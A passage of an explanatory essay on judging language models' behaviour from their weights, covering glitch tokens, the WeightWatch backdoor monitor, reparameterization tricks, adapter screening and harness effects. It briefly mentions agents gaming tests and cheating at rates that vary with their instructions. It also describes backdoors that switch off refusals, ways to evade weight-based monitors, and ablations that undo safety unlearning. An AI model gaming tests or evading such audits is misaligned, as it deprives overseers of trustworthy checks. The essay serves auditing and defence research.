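The method was tested on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The statistics tracked how often each token had appeared in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Prompting the model with each of the 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were among the 993 that the statistics ranked in the top 2%. Testing only those 993 would have missed the other 16. But the method depends on how the model was trained. For example, an earlier OLMo was trained without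 weight decay, and the norms of its input embeddings were of no use.

Later work has found the ranking less reliable on some models. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) took the first 1,000 tokens in the ranking for each of ten models and counted those that the model failed to repeat under three different prompts. The count was 1,000 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 100 for Llama-2-7B, and it averaged 554 across the ten models. Llama 2 has a small vocabulary and may have few glitch tokens to find. *GlitchMiner*'s own method, which runs the model and follows gradients towards tokens that make its predictions uncertain, averaged 612. It found more glitch tokens than the ranking on most models but fewer on Llama 3.1 (568 against 664).

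The number of glitch tokens also depends on what counts as one. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat, spell and count the letters of every token in their vocabularies, and labelled a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. They labelled 22,026 of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 tokens, or 17%, and 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of tokens. Most of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. But some of the failures matter in practice. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but took "fortawesome", a single token, for a game about building forts.

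An open model can also help an auditor examine a closed one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the tokenizer of its open models extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. The blog post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used the open embeddings to look for odd tokens that GPT-5 might share. It found 936 tokens with very small norms, mostly reserved tokens and stray bytes, which had probably never occurred in training. It reports that when GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it returned a Malayalam word for "people". A search for small norms alone would have missed the Abkhaz word, which was not among the 936.

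Miyashita used the singular vectors of the output matrix to group tokens. Each left singular vector gives every token a score, and the paper lists the twenty highest-scoring tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the tightest group was English words spelled with the long s (ſ), which printers dropped around 1800. The rows for these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data contained a lot of old print, and that this text had a dominant influence on the matrix.

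Under-training may better explain why the rows are alike. Land and Bartolo had found many tokens with a long s among the under-trained ones in the previous Gemma generation, and under-trained tokens end up pointing the same way because training pushes them all in the same direction. The calculation shows that the rows are alike, but not why. Miyashita's finding that Qwen has groups of offensive tokens before and after its safety training calls for the same caution, because the tokenizer determines which tokens exist, and their presence doesn't show how often the model writes them.

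### What an attention head copies

An attention head lets the model carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its weights control where it looks and what it passes on. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic showed how to read off the second part by multiplying four matrices:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

For an attention head, the matrix M = W_U W_O W_V W_E can be computed from the weights alone. W_E turns tokens into embeddings, W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and W_U turns activations into logits. M has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row i and column j is the amount the head adds to the logit of token i when it attends only to token j.

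With a vocabulary of "cat" and "dog", M might have rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2). When the head looks at "cat", it adds 3 to the logit of "cat" and subtracts 1 from that of "dog". Looking at "dog" likewise raises the logit of "dog" and lowers that of "cat". Large positive numbers on the diagonal mean that the head copies the tokens it looks at. A similar product, using the head's query and key matrices, shows which tokens it tends to look at.

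Computing M requires only the weights and gives the same table each time, apart from rounding. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the table has more than 16 billion entries, so analysts usually reduce it to a summary, such as the share of columns in which the diagonal entry is the largest. M is only an approximation in most of the model, because heads beyond the first layer read activations that earlier layers have altered. M omits both those changes and what later layers do with the heads' output.

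### WeightWatch: directions from a weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply SVD to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. Their method, WeightWatch, is unrelated to WeightWatcher. It rests on a fact about training. If a matrix is trained repeatedly on one input v, every step changes it by some column of numbers times vᵀ, so the total change has only one singular direction. Planting a backdoor comes fairly close to this, because many training examples share the same trigger. The backdoor should therefore show up among the largest singular directions of the change. WeightWatch looks for it in four steps:

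1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write results into the model's running activations (the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection) and subtract the base model's version from the fine-tuned one.
2. Decompose each difference and keep the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At each token, compute the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values seen.
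4. Flag any later input that goes outside the recorded range on any direction, then widen the range to include it.

In the earlier example, the top direction was (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 with it, and activations of (8, −6) have a similarity of 0. If similarities in ordinary conversations stay between −0.3 and 0.5, the monitor flags only (3, 4).

Steps 1 and 2 need two weight files and no data. Steps 3 and 4 need a running model and enough conversations to keep the number of false alarms acceptable to the auditor. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one's value on a given direction is equally likely to have any rank among the n, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower,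 probably because an odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. The figures below show the share of triggered conversations that the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's reply, and the share of ordinary conversations that it flagged by mistake.

| How the backdoor got in | Trigger | Triggered, flagged | Ordinary, flagged |
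|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| Adapter | Several strings together | 100% | 0.38% |
| Adapter | Any one of several strings | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Adapter | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| Adapter | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Training all weights (15 checkpoints) | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Training all weights (15 checkpoints) | Two strings together | 100% | 0.59% |
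| Training all weights (15 checkpoints) | Either of two strings | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback (5 models) | One string | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The paper's introduction gives the range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect the monitor did badly there because two of the trigger strings, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the ranges. They trained a replacement with rarer strings and call its result much better. The share flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain at most part of the problem. A backdoor with several alternative triggers may be harder to catch because its training examples have less in common.

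The results also depend on how the backdoor was trained. An earlier set of models had all their weights trained, on a poorer dataset that made them somewhat incoherent. For those models, the three shares were 99%, 56% and 73%. Results also varied between checkpoints. The 93.33% is an average that includes some checkpoints at which the monitor flagged everything and one at which it flagged 65%.

Detection is much less reliable without subtracting the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly for the five models trained on poisoned feedback, accepting about 10% false alarms. They caught every triggered conversation on two models, but only 43% and 45% on two others and 7% on the last, which is less than they would have caught by flagging 10% of conversations at random. With the base model subtracted, WeightWatch did far better on these five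 models than BEAT, a detector that uses only outputs. BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered conversations at a 2% false alarm rate, though it was tested on more varied conversations than its developers had used.

Unlearning, which trains a model to lose some knowledge or ability, is a harder test. The monitor had to flag questions about the removed topic. It flagged 91% of conversations for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95.42% for one trained to break off harmful answers, but only 36.21% for Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 2%.

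The directions can also be used to change behaviour. When an input goes out of range along a direction, removing the part of the activations that lies along it partly undoes the fine-tuning. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2, and this technique raised it to 56.2. On the model that breaks off harmful answers, attacks that combined the technique with a short opening phrase succeeded 82% of the time, while the best earlier attack in the comparison succeeded 9.6% of the time. The technique was less effective on the Harry Potter model, which recovered the name of the series but credited the books to R. L. Stine. These experiments are good evidence that some of the directions help cause the behaviour, which flagging inputs alone could not show.

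### Reading the directions of ordinary models

The last three models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined were the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in which no one had planted anything. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction, collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosine similarity. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten from each end in at most ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in the summaries.

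| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| "politi-" | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Some of these differences showed up in behaviour. Given 50 prompts for which an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented Qwen's frequent emoji use before. But Llama used far fewer emojis than OLMo, although it had twice as many emoji directions.

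OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the keyword counts could also be checked against it. The data did contain Midjourney prompts, at about 0.1% of examples. But political content made up 2% to 4% and produced no political directions, while mathematics made up 5% to 8% and produced 15. Zhong and Raghunathan explain this by saying that data can be present without changing the model much, and OLMo is poor at mathematics. The keyword counts therefore don't reliably show what the training data contains.

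The summaries also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations at one end were about Chinese politics, and the rest ranged from programming to the First World War. A ten-word summary could not cover all these topics, and it mentioned only sentences breaking off. The choice of conversations limits the auditor more. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, a direction that belongs to the backdoor looks like any other, so the weights may contain evidence that the auditor cannot recognise.

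### How far "the same on every run" holds

Only the hash is exactly repeatable everywhere. The other measurements involve rounding, so they can differ slightly between chips and software libraries, as a model's logits can. A change in the sixth digit of a norm is harmless unless it moves the value across a sharp cutoff. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore allow a margin of 0.01 around their ranges and ignore the last three layers, where the numbers were less stable.

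Flipping the signs of both vectors in a singular vector pair gives another correct pair, however precise the arithmetic. In the earlier example, ΔW turns (0.8, 0.6) into 20 × (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) into 20 × (−0.6, −0.8), and the software returns one pair or the other. WeightWatch records both the lowest and highest similarity, so a flipped sign doesn't change its flags. Miyashita's code lists only the highest-scoring tokens. If another library flips the sign, the code will list the tokens that previously scored lowest, and an auditor who expects the same words will think the model has changed. Printing both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens avoids this.

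Tied singular values cause a similar problem. A matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) stretches every direction by 5, so any two perpendicular directions are a valid answer. When singular values are close but not equal, the answer is unique, but a small change in the weights can rotate the vectors or swap their order. This might move a direction from 20th to 21st place and out of WeightWatch's list. The span of a group of neighbouring vectors usually changes less than any single vector in the group.

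For very large matrices, analysts often use randomized algorithms, which quickly approximate the matrix's top directions by multiplying it by random vectors. The result varies with the seed, especially when singular values are close together.

Many models also circulate in several copies. *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2* reports that OpenAI stored the weights of the models' expert layers, at least 90% of all the weights, at 4.25 bits each. A copy converted to 16 bits or compressed further has a different hash and slightly different statistics. Differences from a base model are especially sensitive to rounding, because fine-tuning often changes a weight by less than rounding does. If rounding to multiples of 5 turned the example's ΔW into rows (10, 5) and (10, 10), its singular values would be 17.8 and 2.8 instead of 20 and 5.

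Two weight files can hold different numbers and still compute the same function. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that swapping neurons within a layer and adjusting the next layer to match leaves a network's function unchanged. The swap completely changes the file's hash and the weight difference from the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that a developer could defeat WeightWatch by reordering neurons this way, although the sudden jump in the norm of the weight difference would reveal it.

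The auditor's choices probably matter more than any of this. The auditor has to decide which layers and matrices to examine, how many directions to keep, where a tail begins, and whether to inspect the top 2% or 5% of tokens. These choices should be fixed in advance and published with the resulting number, as a benchmark's configuration should be.

Tools that have to be trained are even less repeatable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features", in the hope that people can interpret each one. Its training requires data and starts from random numbers, so it is not a weight-derived measurement, even though auditors use it to look inside a model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds share only about 30% of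 their features.

Chanin then tested whether the usual quality scores can at least be used to tell which design is better. He trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. The same variant scored best for all three seeds on nine metrics, two different variants scored best on 16, and a different variant scored best for each seed on the other nine. Choosing winners at random would give about two, 19 and 13, so the metrics carry some information, but anybody who trains each variant once is likely to be misled. The four variants were quite similar, and Chanin found much better agreement between metrics when the designs differed more.

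Re-scoring one fixed autoencoder with five seeds also gave different results. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for the steadiest metrics and 23% for one version of targeted probe perturbation, which removes features and checks whether the model loses only the concept they are supposed to represent. Another version of that metric was among the nine that always produced the same winner. But its scores fell as the autoencoders trained, so its perfectly consistent results ranked a barely trained autoencoder above a finished one.

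## Whether a number computed from weights describes behaviour

There is a tempting argument for replacing behavioural tests with a calculation on the weights:

1. The weights, together with the architecture, fix the probability p(y|x) of every output after every prompt.
2. Once the auditor has chosen a setting, a distribution of prompts D and a score g, those probabilities fix the behavioural quantity B.
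3. A number computed from the weights can therefore stand in for a behavioural test.

The first two steps are correct, but they imply only that some function of the weights gives B exactly, not that a particular statistic m(θ) is that function. The text of a detective novel determines who the murderer is, but you can't tell who it is from the word count, even though that is also computed from the text. For m to substitute for B, models with the same m must have roughly the same B, at least among the models the auditor will encounter. A single number discards almost all the information in billions of weights, and that may include what matters for B.

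A number m computed from a model's weights can fail to describe the model's behaviour, because m can change a lot after a harmless change to the weights and stay the same after a harmful one.

### The same function with different weights

The network f(x) = 3·relu(2x), where relu turns negative numbers into zero, has one input and two weights. Its output is 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and the squared norm of its weights is 2² + 3² = 13. Multiplying the weight 2 by 10 and dividing the weight 3 by 10 gives 0.3·relu(20x), which has the same output for every x but a squared norm of 400.09.

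Any two positive weights whose product is 6 give this function, so the squared norm of the weights can be any number from 12 upwards. The product alone determines what the network does.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have the same freedom in several places. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix W_V and later by an output matrix W_O, with no nonlinear step on the values in between. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W_V with R W_V and W_O with W_O R⁻¹ changes nothing, because

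(W_O R⁻¹)(R W_V) = W_O W_V

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that each head allows its own choice of R. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output can identify only the product W_O W_V. The norm of W_O is therefore as arbitrary as the norm in the toy example. The choice of R does not change the norm of W_O W_V, or the table M that shows which tokens a head copies, since M contains this product.

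The gated layers in many recent models compute

W_down (gate(x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes out the rescaling for these layers: multiply any row of W_up by 10, divide the matching column of W_down by 10, and leave the gate alone. Not every layer allows this. As *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out, some models without gates pass the rescaled numbers through GELU, a smooth relative of relu. GELU(10z) is not 10·GELU(z), so the trick would change the function.

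LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind of adapter, stores the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Multiplying one thin matrix by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the product unchanged, so the norm of either thin matrix is arbitrary in a way that the norm of their product is not.

In many models, one can rotate the activations that pass between layers and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the model's outputs stay the same. This rotates the singular vectors of even a product such as W_O W_V, but leaves its singular values unchanged. An auditor who compares directions between two models therefore has to know that both use the same coordinates.

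A model's weights are sometimes rewritten in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, without any intent to deceive. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) notes that some compression software evens out the weights of neighbouring layers before rounding them, and some rotates the activations before deleting rows and columns of the weight matrices. Kim examined a common way of deciding which attention heads a model can do without, which ranks heads by the size of their gradients and so needs inputs as well as weights. Kim rewrote a sentiment classifier without changing its predictions, then removed 22 heads from each version according to the ranking. The two lists of removed heads differed in four heads. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. This was the most extreme of 14 such trials.

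A measurement can give the same result when repeated and still change when a model's internals are altered without affecting its outputs. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a score that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved document contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The score involves random shuffling, but new random seeds changed none of 1,200 decisions. Rotating the activations of five models, without changing their outputs, changed a median of 26% of decisions. Scores built to ignore rotations separated good documents from bad about as well, so in this case sensitivity to rotation had no benefit.

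Karasan's criterion is that a statistic offered as a property of a model's function must stay the same under every rewriting of the weights that preserves the function. It doesn't apply to statistics with other purposes, such as a hash, which should change whenever the weights do.

### Nearly the same weights with different behaviour

Suppose a model has separate input and output embedding matrices and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Swapping the input embeddings of "approve" and "reject" changes only two rows of the input matrix. The model then reads each word as the other, but behaves exactly as before on prompts that contain neither. Reordering a matrix's rows changes neither its norm nor its singular values, so any exponent fitted to the spectrum of singular values also stays the same.

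An auditor with the original file would find the swap at once, because the difference between the two files has only two non-zero rows. The size of the difference would be much less informative than its location. Without a provable bound on behaviour, a small distance between two models' weights doesn't guarantee that they agree on every prompt.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour one of them. Paul reversed the labels so that the model learned to favour the worse reply, which was the more harmful one for one group of adapters and the less helpful one for the other. The training was otherwise the same.

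In a pilot, adapters from the two groups had the same norms when Paul trained them for the same number of steps, but their behaviour differed. In the full experiment, the first group complied with an average of 26.6% of 330 harmful requests and the second with 15.3%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary adapters.

An earlier pilot showed that averaging can hide a change in the weights. After 600 training steps, the averaged statistics of the harmful adapters were within 4% of those of ordinary ones, although Paul reports that behaviour had diverged most by then. A classifier that used separate figures for each layer could still distinguish the two groups.

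### Early evidence from word vectors and small networks

These examples show that a statistic can fail, but not how often real ones do. Researchers faced this question years ago with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures stereotypes in these embeddings. If "physician" has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with male words and 0.3 with female words, its association score is the difference, 0.2. WEAT compares these scores between two groups of words, such as career words and family words.

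Many papers assumed that lowering WEAT would make the systems built on the embeddings fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They edited embeddings to make them more or less stereotyped, built systems on each version, and measured the systems' errors. Some systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Others worked out which person an English pronoun refers to, and counted as biased if, for example, they did worse when "she" referred to a farmer than when it referred to a nurse.

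No relationship held across all conditions. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias when the embeddings came from word2vec and no significant correlation when they came from fastText. In some hate-speech experiments, the correlation was negative.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the measures being compared addressed different stereotypes. One WEAT word list contrasts mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun test is about jobs. Katô and Miyao drew new word lists from the test data so that both measures addressed the same stereotype. Correlations were then moderate to high for some measures of application bias, but still weak or absent for others. Part of the original failure to correlate therefore came from comparing different properties, which is easy to do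 when a statistic has a broad name such as "bias".

For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 tiny image classifiers with 4,970 parameters each. They reduced each network to 56 numbers, such as the mean, variance and quartiles of the weights in each layer, and trained a second program to predict accuracy from these numbers. Its predictions explained at least 98% of the variation in accuracy among networks it had not seen.

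Much of this success could have come from just recognising failed training, because many of the networks had failed to learn and were close to guessing. The program also ranked less familiar networks less well. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, was 0.85 to 0.93 for networks trained on the same images as the networks the program had learned from. It was 0.60 to 0.80 for networks trained on other images, and 0.28 to 0.59 for much larger networks of another design.

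Unterthiner and colleagues also multiplied all of a network's parameters by one factor, which they treat as harmless for relu networks. Large factors barely changed the predicted accuracy, but factors of 0.1 and 0.001 changed it by more than 11 percentage points on average. This isn't clear evidence of a failure of invariance, because the rescaling is harmless only in networks without bias terms (constants added in each layer), and these networks have them. Shrinking all the parameters makes the bias terms relatively more important, so the networks may really have lost some accuracy.

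### Gaussian probing and its rivals

Platforms that host image models face a case in which testing outputs is out of the question. Users upload adapters, some of them made to produce child sexual abuse material, and generating such an image to check would itself be illegal in many places. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose Gaussian probing. An image generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The method has four stages:

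1. Load the adapter into its base model and draw a random starting state.
2. Run the denoising steps with no prompt, and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average them over the steps and over many starting states, 1,024 in the main experiments, without ever turning the result into a picture.
4. Give the averages to a classifier trained on adapters of known origin.

Gaussian probing runs the weights on inputs, so it is not weight-derived. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared it with a classifier that works on compressed copies of the raw weights, testing how well each separated adapters trained on adult sexual images from adapters trained on innocuous ones. When the test adapters came from image collections new to both methods, the raw-weight classifier did better on two of three base models.

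The raw-weight classifier could distinguish even two innocuous collections, so its success depended partly on peculiarities of the collections, not only on their content. On the same two base models, Gaussian probing was close to chance at distinguishing innocuous collections.

Adapters from a public platform revealed another shortcut. The makers of sexual adapters tended to use larger ones, and a classifier given only the norm of each layer did about as well as one using raw weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues then rescaled every layer's change to a norm of 1. The raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. They describe the rescaling as preserving the adapter's function, but halving an adapter's change weakens its effect, unlike in the toy example, where one weight grows as the other shrinks. The experiment therefore shows that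 Gaussian probing withstands one plausible evasion, but not that it is invariant to changes in the weights that leave behaviour the same.

In a test where authorised organisations held the material, the method also identified every adapter specialised for child abuse images. There were only 18, 34 and 74 such adapters for the three base models. Using raw weights gave worse results, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87.

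Weights alone can still be a useful guide to behaviour. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute published a better weight-derived measure in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the left singular vector with the largest singular value from the change in each layer's weights, and trained a simple classifier on these directions. They used harmless stand-ins for CSAM, such as the apparent age of people in ordinary portraits, and reported their results as AUROCs.

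| What the adapters differ in | Leading direction, from weights | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age of the people shown | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus of animal | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the last figure to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each picks up something the other misses. The choice of statistic mattered a great deal, as layer norms reached only 0.850 on the seven subjects. Multiplying an adapter by 4 or 0.25 had no effect on the score for age, as expected, because scaling doesn't change any direction. The directions come from the product of the adapter's two thin matrices, so replacing these with other matrices that have the same product doesn't change them either.

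Leading directions may be informative in language models too. The adapters examined in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mostly had the effect of adding a vector along a single direction, even on unrelated text. But Africa and colleagues needed a separate detector for each base model. They also mention two moderately effective ways to evade detection but withhold the details.

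Both teams predict what an adapter's maker trained it on, which is not quite the same as how the adapter behaves. That prediction may be enough for a platform deciding whether to host a file. An auditor asking how often a model misbehaves also needs to know how the training data affects behaviour. The prediction can also be incomplete, since some political training data was not visible in the leading directions of Zhong and Raghunathan's language models.

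### Weight statistics and safety in language models

Paul tested whether a score computed from weights correlates with a model's behaviour. A classifier learned to separate 10 ordinary adapters from adapters with reversed preferences, using the norms, spectra and singular vectors of their weight changes. Across 24 adapters, its score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests the adapted model complied with.

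The correlation is weaker evidence about severity than it seems. Almost every score was close to 0 or 1, so, as Paul acknowledges, the correlation mostly reflects the split between ordinary and altered adapters. The ordinary adapters were all trained with supervised fine-tuning and the altered ones with DPO, so the classifier may have detected only the training method. It also gave scores near 1 to adapters trained to be unhelpful, though these were hardly more willing than ordinary ones to comply with harmful requests.

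Among the adapters trained towards harmful replies, the plain norm of the weight change had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Longer training had increased both. The norm can be a good indicator of compliance among adapters that share a base model, training recipe and purpose, but an auditor who already knows these three things about an adapter has little need for it.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, tested local volume, a quantity with more theory behind it. A model's local volume is roughly the size of the region around its weights in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. Software estimates it by moving the weights in random directions and recording how far they can move before the output probabilities shift by a set amount. EleutherAI thought that models engaged in elaborate strategies might be easier to disturb and so have smaller volumes.

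The group tested this on POSER, a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned models. Adding noise to activations had already identified these models well. When the group added noise to the weights instead, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the others on average, although the prediction was that they would change more. The amount of change separated the two groups poorly, whether a larger or a smaller change was taken as the sign of misalignment. Restricting the noise to one layer didn't help.

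Local volume was no better at flagging unusual inputs. Treating a small volume as suspicious gave an average AUROC of 0.38, worse than guessing, and a more elaborate version reached 0.57. A standard outlier score on activations reached 0.76. EleutherAI dropped the project on the grounds that parameters are inherently meaningless. Africa and colleagues' results make that hard to accept as a general claim. The method more likely failed because random directions in a space with billions of dimensions almost never line up with the few that matter.

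### What would validate a weight-derived measure

A measure should predict behaviour in models that its developers did not use to build it. Holding out a random share of the models is not enough, because near-copies may end up in both the training and test sets. Unterthiner and colleagues found this risk in an earlier study, which had trained three copies of each network that differed only in their random seeds. The copies were so similar that a program could score well on one by memorising the others. A stricter test holds out whole base models, training methods and data sources, fixes the threshold in advance, and includes enough models. Paul's classifier made no mistakes on 11 held-out adapters, but a classifier with a true error rate of 24% would do the same about one time in 20.

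The second test is whether the measure stays the same when the weights are rewritten in a way that doesn't change the model's outputs. Kim rewrites the weights, confirms on a set of inputs that the outputs are numerically the same, and then compares the measure and any decision based on it. If the outputs differ, the comparison is invalid. Putting every model into a standard form first can sometimes repair a measure that fails. In the toy network, that could mean making the two weights equal, so that every version has a squared norm of 12. Balancing paired matrices in this way gave identical decisions in all of Kim's audits. A measure must pass this test to support a claim about behaviour, but passing proves little by itself, since the number of layers in a model would pass too.

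The third is a causal test, in which the auditor edits the weights to change the measure and checks whether behaviour changes too, using a random edit of the same size for comparison. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did the first part when they raised and lowered WEAT scores and found that bias in applications did not reliably change with them. WeightWatch did better, because removing its directions from the activations partly undid the fine-tuning. A measure that predicts behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts storms, may still be useful for screening. But a developer can easily defeat such a measure by changing it without changing the behaviour.

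The behavioural score is also meaningless if the edited model no longer works. Paul made some adapters by writing a direction straight into the weights, and the resulting models produced only repetitive nonsense. Llama Guard, an automatic judge, classified 99.4% of this output as unsafe. GPT-4o classified none of the 300 replies it was given as harmful.

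## How behaviour depends on the prompt and the setting

Even a well-validated weight-derived measure leaves out the setting in which a model runs. The problem follows from two premises:

1. What a deployed model does depends on its weights and its setting.
2. A weight-derived number m(θ) depends on the weights only.
3. Therefore m(θ) has the same value in every setting of one model, and an auditor cannot use it to tell in which setting the model behaves worse.

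In Kouremetis's experiment, sterner instructions cut cheating by about three quarters without changing the weights, which illustrates the first premise. A better statistic doesn't avoid the conclusion either. If a model cheats in 10% of cases in one setting and 40% in another, any single figure for both must be off by at least 15 percentage points in one of them, because even the midpoint, 25%, is 15 points from each.

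Numbers computed from a model's weights can still help an auditor compare two models in the same setting, or estimate one model's average behaviour over a fixed mix of settings. But anyone reporting these results has to name the setting or mix, and the results may not hold once an operator changes it.

### A rule instead of a number

A defender of weight analysis can object that a good enough analysis could return a rule, such as "if the input contains A, the model does B", rather than a single number. The weights fix p(y|x) for every prompt x, and x includes the system prompt, tool results and messages from other agents. One rule could therefore cover many settings, including some that nobody has tried.

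A rule that gives the conditions under which a model behaves a certain way would be worth far more to an auditor than a norm, but it has to specify the settings it covers. The rule "if the instructions state that code passing the tests is accepted, the agent games the tests" might fail when the sentence is in a file that the agent opens, when the agent expects a person to review the code, or when the instructions are in Spanish. Each exception adds a condition. A rule with every condition included would be about as complicated as the model itself, so in practice the analyst has to stop adding conditions at some point and state which settings the rule covers.

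An auditor who knows that some feature X of the input can trigger misbehaviour also needs to know how often X occurs, which is not in the weights. If a model misbehaves on half of the inputs that contain X and on no others, it will misbehave on 1% of an operator's inputs if 2% of them contain X, and on 30% if 60% do. The weights also don't record which tools an operator will connect, or whether the software will delete the model's notes between steps.

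### One model in two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that deleting a model's notes can greatly change its score. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and it scores well if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, connects every model to the games through the same simple harness.

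OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to two features of the test harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

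ARC Prize now reports results from its standard harness and from a "provider adapter" that uses the developer's way of managing memory. The figures below for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the last two models come from a news article by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
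| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Any statistic computed from a model's weights would be the same in both columns. Comparisons between models also change with the harness. Gemini 4 Argon is 20.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but only 2.5 points behind with an adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal, so "the best model on ARC-AGI-3" is ambiguous without a named harness.

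Parts of the setting also interact. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning the tester allowed. It scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 17.5% at the low setting but, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings. The effect of reasoning effort on one harness would therefore have been a poor guide to its effect on the other.

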